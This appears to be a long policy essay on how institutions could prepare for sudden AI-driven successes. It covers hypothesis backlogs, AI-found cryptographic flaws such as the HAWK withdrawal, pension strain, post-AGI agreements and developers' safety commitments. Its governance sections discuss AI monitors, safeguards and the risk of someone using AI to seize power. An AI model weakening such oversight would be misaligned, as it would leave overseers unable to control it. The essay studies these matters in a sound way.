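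Some of the saved time goes on checking what the AI produced. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it this way. A quarter of seven saved hours is an hour and three-quarters, so much of the time can still be left over. Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that Codreanu doesn't expect the need for checking to disappear as models improve, because replication and clinical testing are part of how science works.

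The later stages limit how much AI can speed up the whole. If a project takes five years and four of them are laboratory work, it will still take four years even if AI does everything else instantly. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) makes the same general point. It also reports that 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is consistent with this limit because a project that takes four years instead of five is still faster. These scientists had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

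A backlog of hypotheses is much less worrying than a backlog of patients. No laboratory has tested every idea it had, and a longer list might help if scientists can choose well from it. A laboratory that tests ten hypotheses a year, of which one in ten is right, makes one discovery a year however long its list is. If it chose better and one in five were right, it would make two. Codreanu is optimistic that AI could help to score hypotheses. But about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and a score that favoured the ideas that were easiest to test would push them further towards safer projects.

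So the survey points to a forgone gain, though perhaps not a large one. It also has weaknesses. Google, which sells AI, led the research, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent users. The researchers also didn't measure whether the untested hypotheses were any good.

### Young mathematicians and unread proofs

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and computers can now check their proofs quickly, but people still have to understand the proofs. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code that people hadn't yet understood. Somebody will have to find the ideas in it, explain them and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

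People who are now students would do much of the work of understanding proofs over the next few decades, but many of them may leave academic mathematics. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems. If they leave, mathematics will lose some of its capacity to understand proofs just as far more proofs arrive.

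The figure is easy to overinterpret, though. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has already applied for a job at a bank. The survey also spread through word of mouth and group chats, which may have attracted the most worried people. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check.

The written comments are more useful, because they suggest that institutions are causing part of the problem. One respondent's biggest source of stress was not knowing how universities would judge applicants. If hiring committees keep counting papers, an applicant can use AI to produce dozens without fully understanding them, and whoever can afford the best models has an advantage. Of the respondents who said how they paid for their AI subscriptions, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves. Another respondent wanted journals, departments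 and funders to state officially what they expect, instead of leaving individuals to give their own opinions.

A hiring committee could settle its criteria in a few meetings, which is far less work than training a new generation of mathematicians. One respondent suggested that journals reject any paper whose author can't submit a video lecture explaining it. An AI could write the script, so a live talk with questions would be a better test, but it would take more of the referees' time. Strain on reviewing was already among respondents' most widely shared worries, whatever they thought of AI.

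### Flaws that attackers can find too

In software maintenance, a backlog can be dangerous. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a security community in which AI finds so many bugs that people struggle to sort, confirm and repair them. Unlike an untested hypothesis, an unrepaired flaw can let in an attacker, who may have found it with the same kind of AI. If finding flaws becomes easy long before repairing them does, users could be less safe than they were when flaws were hard to find.

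Bad reports take up the same people's time as good ones. The volunteers behind curl, a program that much of the internet uses to transfer data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after being swamped by AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Ending the payments is a way to reduce the number of reports, but it may also discourage people who find real flaws and want to be paid for reporting them.

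AI can also write software fixes, but a maintainer has to make sure that each fix doesn't break something else, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. A small firm with one overworked technician may take months to install a fix, even if it was ready quickly.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

Cryptographers dealt with one AI-found flaw in less than a day. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message is genuine, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. In May 2026 the American standards agency NIST chose it as one of nine candidates for further review (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model then found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 and with occasional guidance from one researcher. For the smallest version of HAWK,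 the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Anthropic showed the attack to the scheme's designers in June and published it on 28 July. Another cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and the designers withdrew the scheme some 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

Several things made this easy. Nobody was using HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. NIST had eight other candidates, and the designers could withdraw theirs without anyone's permission. The result was also easy to check. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that anyone could run the code and watch it recover keys from a deliberately weakened version of the scheme. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the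 key size to restore their intended strength, and HAWK's whole appeal was its efficiency. The news can't have been a complete shock either. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

The second result Anthropic published that day mattered less but was harder to absorb. It was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. The attack requires far too much computation to run, so people had to check the reasoning rather than test it. The model found the attack in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that it was right.

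A serious flaw in a scheme already in use would be harder still to deal with. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards that organisations are now adopting. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that a group of 21 cryptographers found no practical threat, because at the key sizes in use the attack needs far more computing resources than the attacks already known. If it had been practical, companies would have had to change every product that relied on the two standards, and an email from a designer could not have settled the matter.

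Some of HAWK's advantages can be built into schemes that people already use. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same group recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly swap one scheme for another. It also wants standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Organisations then have to accept lower efficiency every day to have a replacement they may never need.

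### Ten more years of life

A medical breakthrough could benefit almost everyone and still overload a pension system. Suppose people work from 25 to 65 and die at 85, and every age group is the same size. There are then two workers for each pensioner, so a pension of half the average wage costs each worker 25% of their pay. If a new treatment adds ten years of life, retirement lasts 30 years instead of 20, and the cost rises to 37.5% of pay.

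The government could cut pensions by a third or raise the retirement age. Raising it to 71 years and eight months would restore the ratio of two workers to each pensioner. People would spend six years and eight months of their extra decade at work and the rest in retirement, which seems worthwhile if the added years are healthy. If they are years of illness, many people won't be able to work, and health care will cost more.

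The money wouldn't run out immediately. If the treatment reached everyone at once, the number of pensioners would grow by 5% of its original size each year for ten years. But pension rules change slowly. In 1983 the US Congress voted to raise the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, and the change won't be complete until 2027. Congress chose the long schedule partly to be fair to people who had already planned their retirement. Here the government would have to raise the age by more than three times as much in less than a quarter of the time.

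Economic growth could achieve this instead. If wages rise by 20%, a worker who keeps 62.5% of their pay takes home as much as when they kept 75% of their old wage. But if AI lowers wages, the government will need another source of money just as the bill grows.

None of this makes the treatment a net loss. The higher cost is mostly a transfer from workers to pensioners, and nearly all the workers will be pensioners later. A botched response could still ruin the people who retire in the wrong year, or leave younger workers paying for pensions they won't receive themselves.

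### Can AI speed institutions up?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They contrast this with what they call technological determinism, the view that superintelligence will remove these limits. They find that view among many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics.

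Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They complain that people often end the discussion there instead of asking how to make trials faster. Amodei gave one answer in the 2024 essay, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He has a point, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. But testing whether a drug prevents dementia ten years later takes ten years, unless doctors can find an early sign that reliably predicts dementia.

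The disagreement is about which step is slow and whether AI can do it. When the slow step was rewriting a proof for a computer, AI cut the time from years to days. It can also read 10,000 applications overnight, but it can't make mice age faster or consent to a new pension law on voters' behalf. Robots may eventually speed up laboratory work, but the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the work of officials and editors.

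Even where AI can do an institution's work, it may also increase the amount of work to be done. Suppose AI doubles the capacity of the office in the queue example to 200 cases a month, but makes applying so easy that applications triple from 90 to 270 a month. The office used to decide cases in three days, but now its backlog grows by 70 cases a month.

For the next few years, the evidence seems to favour Kapoor and colleagues where work is physical or needs many people's agreement. The evidence for their view is weaker where an institution's delays come mostly from reading and checking, which AI is quickly getting better at. Institutions also differ in whether they choose to let AI do these jobs, so their slowness today is poor evidence of how slow they must be.

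### When it pays to wait

Slow adoption protects people when someone uses the time to learn how well a technology works. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In real hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alerts. A trial on a few wards could have revealed this before the other wards relied on it.

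How long a trial should last depends on how many deaths the delay would cause and how many the trial could prevent. Suppose a new tool has a 90% chance of saving ten lives a month across a country's hospitals, and a 10% chance of distracting doctors and causing five deaths a month, which nobody would notice for five years. A three-month trial that showed whether the tool works would lead to 27 deaths in expectation, because there is a 90% chance that it would delay a good tool, but it would prevent 30, because there is a 10% chance that it would avert 300. That trial is just worth running. A four-month trial is not, because the expected deaths from delay would rise to 36, and in a three-year trial they would exceed 300.

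The trial requires those three months. If the application first sits in a regulator's backlog for three months, another 27 people die and nobody learns anything from the wait. A regulator could clear its backlog and keep every test, but regulators and their critics often argue about delay as if it were all the same.

Delay can also help people who never use the new tool. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people time to shape its effects, but they object when protecting the status quo becomes the goal. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers. A city that phases the cars in over five years accepts some extra accidents, but it can use the time to retrain its taxi drivers. A ban without retraining also leads to extra accidents and leaves the drivers no better prepared when it ends.

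## What to agree before the good news arrives

A city can wait until self-driving cars appear to retrain its taxi drivers, but other preparations have to start earlier. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can leave some problems to a future superintelligence. They see little point in searching without AI for drugs that AI will soon find much faster, or in doing much now about nanotechnology, which will probably come late.

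Someone could use a moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the better AI that came later. Some preparations also take years, because treaties need negotiating, officials serve fixed terms and people need time to learn a subject. Early rules also tend to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by about 2027, and the most recent important one has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Finally, people will accept some agreements only while nobody knows who will win.

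### Why winners break fair deals

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will no longer want to carry it out when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that refuses to protect houses on a flood plain, hoping to stop people from building there. But people know that if they build anyway, the government will prefer paying for a dam to letting them drown.

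Promises to share the gains from AI have the same weakness. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows why with an example. In the first stage, the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of dominating the other. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

Suppose that what a country cares about is the logarithm of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth as much to each country as a guaranteed

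√(10,000 × 1) = 100 units.

The deal offers fifty times that, so both should sign.

In the second stage, one country has won and could take the other's 5,000 units. Let *q* be the chance that the attempt fails and leaves it with only 1 unit. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the winner keeps its promise if

(1 − *q*) ln 10,000 < ln 5,000,

which means that *q* must be above about 7.5%. That is a fairly small risk of retaliation, but a country with overwhelming superiority might face none at all. The same arithmetic sets a deadline for signing. A country that is more than about 92% sure of winning will refuse an even split.

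This result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A ruler who valued every unit equally would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and reject the deal even at the start. Early agreement is therefore most promising between parties who care more about avoiding total loss than about owning everything.

Early deals can also be unwise. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* therefore suggests limits, such as letting people commit at most 10% of what they may later own.

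### What a workable promise contains

A promise to act later needs a trigger that outsiders can observe. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that the critical period has begun once AI has automated half of the labour of machine-learning researchers. They worry that if each advance is modest, there will never be an obvious moment to act. But AI already does most of Anthropic's programming, and a company could argue either way about whether that counts as half of its researchers' labour.

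Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a more precise trigger. The company will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase.

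Even this threshold leaves room for argument. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If METR measured progress the way Anthropic's policy does, a small measurement error could decide whether the threshold had been met. An earlier threshold with milder consequences, which the policy mentions as a possibility, would make that error matter less.

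Someone who doesn't profit from the answer should decide whether the trigger has been met. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes letting four outside organisations, including METR, examine its safeguards from inside the company. The rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are useful because an assessor who hopes to work for OpenAI has a reason to be lenient. The company still chooses its assessors. Regulators could choose them instead and charge the cost to all the developers.

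The promise also needs a default for while people are still arguing. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether its models had passed a danger threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). That is the right default when the danger is a net loss, but when the danger is a forgone gain, the default should favour speed. For example, a rule could require a regulator to meet within three days of a successful vaccine trial unless it published a reason for waiting.

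An expiry date limits the damage from a bad rule. *How to make the future better* recommends that any major new institution for governing AI should lapse unless its members reauthorise it. The model is Intelsat, an international satellite project that began in 1964 under interim agreements. But expiry dates can weaken agreements to share power. A country that is ahead when the agreement expires can demand better terms, so both sides may race to get ahead before then. Emergency rules should therefore expire soon, while power-sharing agreements should run for a long time or have no expiry date.

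Lastly, the winner must still have something to lose if it breaks its promise after winning. A fine of $1 billion wouldn't deter a company earning $3 trillion. The company could instead place some of its shares with a third party years earlier and get them back only if it complied. Countries have no higher court to enforce their agreements, so *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that rivals grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations before either gains a decisive lead. This approach resembles Cold War arms control treaties, but it fails if one side can build the decisive technology in secret.

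### A plan for each kind of success

The table shows how a government might combine these parts. The numbers are illustrative. The penalties would go in the contracts or laws behind each row.

| Sudden success | Trigger | First response | Who decides | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment method seems to work | A developer asks to drop a safeguard because of it | Keep the safeguard while auditors test the method on the newest model | Auditors chosen by a regulator | After 90 days for safeguards against small mistakes; only with the auditors' approval for safeguards against disasters |
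| Output jumps | A firm's yearly profit passes 0.1% of world output | Collect the agreed share and spend it only on temporary help | Tax authority | The spending limit after three years; the payments continue |
| Checking becomes cheap | An automated checker matches human inspectors on 1,000 past cases | Run both side by side while experts review the specifications | Standards body with no stake in the checker | After a year, unless the inspectors have caught serious faults that the checker missed |

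The trigger in the alignment row is a developer's request, which is easy to observe, so the plan can start before anyone settles whether the breakthrough is real. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested the profit threshold for the windfall clause, and tax authorities already collect most of the figures needed to check it.

The verification trigger is the weakest. A checker that misses nothing in 1,000 archived cases probably misses fewer than 0.3% of similar ones. But people who want to fool it will submit cases unlike any in the archive, so the human inspectors stay for another year.

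### How developers have treated their own promises

AI companies have made advance commitments since 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

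Anthropic kept part of this commitment in May 2025, when it introduced the stricter safeguards it had promised for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months of the first version.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the pause commitment. It now lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong case that they were safe, but the tests didn't show that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory study didn't settle the question either, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Governments had also done less than the company hoped, and one company might be unable to achieve some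 of the later safeguards alone.

These defects are real, and a company that finds it can't measure its thresholds should change them. But ambiguity alone would only have required better thresholds. Anthropic attributes the new approach to a collective action problem, in which less careful developers would set the pace if a careful one paused. This is close to what the theory of time inconsistency predicts. The promise required little sacrifice in 2023, when dangerous models were far off, and Anthropic withdrew it as the sacrifice grew.

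People disagree about whether this broke a promise. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers consider the commitments broken. But the policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic made this one before reaching the levels concerned. Whether or not the revision counts as breaking a promise, outsiders can't rely much on a promise that its maker can rewrite before it becomes hard to keep.

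Anthropic's new policy includes commitments that apply only if the company is confident that its competitors are doing the same. These are more credible because Anthropic can keep them without falling behind. But if every company waits for proof that the others are acting, none will act, so such commitments depend on outside checks. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, which would at least give the companies something in common to check.

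Anthropic has also set non-binding public goals. One was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That is encouraging, though the company both chose the goal and judged the result.

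OpenAI's record is also mixed. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as its Astra model approached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Even so, two weeks later OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI has since gone further in principle, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

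In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The Straits Times points out that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes his explanation that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable but wants laws that slow it down.

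Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that reaching an extremely dangerous level takes six more generations of models, each helping to build the next. Waiting 14 days each time would then add only 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. The gap is a fair measure of how much more delay a law could require than a company will volunteer. Still, Anthropic gave something up with both of its delays while its rivals carried on, which the White House Accord doesn't require anyone to do.

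### Does rehearsal help?

Pandemic planners have rehearsed far more than AI companies have. In October 2016 British officials spent three days practising for a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They concluded that the country wasn't ready and drew up 22 lessons. By June 2020, months into the COVID pandemic, the government had fully acted on eight of them.

The official inquiry later concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy assumed that a flu virus would spread whatever anyone did, so it focused on coping with the deaths and included little on preventing infections. The exercise had tested only how well officials could carry out the plan, not whether it was the right one.

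South Korea did better. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the country changed its law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019, health officials rehearsed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. When COVID arrived a month later, officials met test manufacturers within a week of the first case and approved a test about a week after that. The United States found its first case at almost the same time but didn't let most laboratories use their own tests until the end of February.

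It's hard to separate the effect of the rehearsal from that of the MERS outbreak, which had frightened people into preparing. But the new law clearly mattered, because without it regulators would have had to follow the slower procedure. Rehearsals seem most useful when somebody has the authority to change a rule afterwards.

People have begun to rehearse for AI too. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments and AI companies while the technology improves. In 2024, its organisers reported on 43 sessions and emphasised that races destabilised the games and that much depended on international cooperation. The sessions can reveal choices that nobody had considered, but they can't show that players make better decisions at work afterwards. The players also know they are supposed to think about disasters. A session in which an alignment method suddenly works,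 and companies ask to drop their monitors the next morning, would test how players respond to good news.

### Rules that stay and delays that cost lives

Emergency rules often last longer than the emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The expiry date forced a debate, but the agencies that used the powers could defend them, while most people who might have objected didn't know whether they had been watched. AI monitoring rules could outlast their purpose in the same way. Requiring anyone who wants an extension to publish what the power has achieved would make renewal harder.

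Delay can also kill people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die eventually without it. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and would live another 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If *P* is the chance that it kills everyone, going ahead gives people more expected years as long as

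(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *P* below about 97%.

One critic pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people now so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would reject. The model also counts only people alive today, so anyone who cares about future generations should accept much less risk. Bostrom acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the model leaves out other important considerations, including the aim of minimising existential risk.

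Most policies would delay AI by weeks or years, so comparing going ahead with never doing so is also the wrong way to judge them. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would lose at most that many lives, even if superintelligence would have saved them all. Extinction would kill about 8 billion, so even someone who counts only living people should accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Gan's model of the AI race, a rule that delayed the endpoint by at most a year lowered the risk by 28 points, although that model started from a very high risk.

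In many of Bostrom's models, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But whoever develops it first has the most to gain from continuing at that point, so anyone who wants a pause would need to arrange it beforehand.

### When preparation pays

Preparing is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the success arrives while the plan is in force, *f* the chance that the plan fits what happens, *L* the loss it would then avoid, and *b* whatever good it does if no success comes. The cost *C* includes the harm from false alarms. The test is

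*pfL* + *b* > *C*.

Suppose a government estimates a 5% chance of a sudden alignment breakthrough and a 25% chance that its plan would fit, in which case the plan would avoid a $10 billion loss. Ignoring *b*, the plan is worth $125 million, so it passes the test at a cost of $50 million but fails at $200 million. If the same auditors would also prevent $100 million in damage from ordinary AI accidents, the plan is worth $225 million and passes at either cost.

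Nobody knows *p* or *L* with any precision, and a planner who sets *L* at $100 trillion can justify almost anything. It helps to work out how unlikely the success would have to be for the plan not to be worth its cost. For this plan, at a cost of $50 million, that threshold is 2%, so people who disagree about whether the chance is 5% or 20% can still agree to prepare.

The safest investments are those with a large *b*. A government that trains auditors, keeps records of AI incidents and lets civil servants use good models securely will benefit even if progress is slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American officials in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available models. Governments can fix that without taking a view on superintelligence.

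Some other measures, such as a windfall clause or a law that lets a regulator meet at short notice, help only if success comes but cost very little until then. Expensive measures that would help in only one future are the hardest to justify, such as a large agency to distribute profits that nobody has yet earned. A government could draft the law for that agency now and hire its staff when profits approach the threshold.
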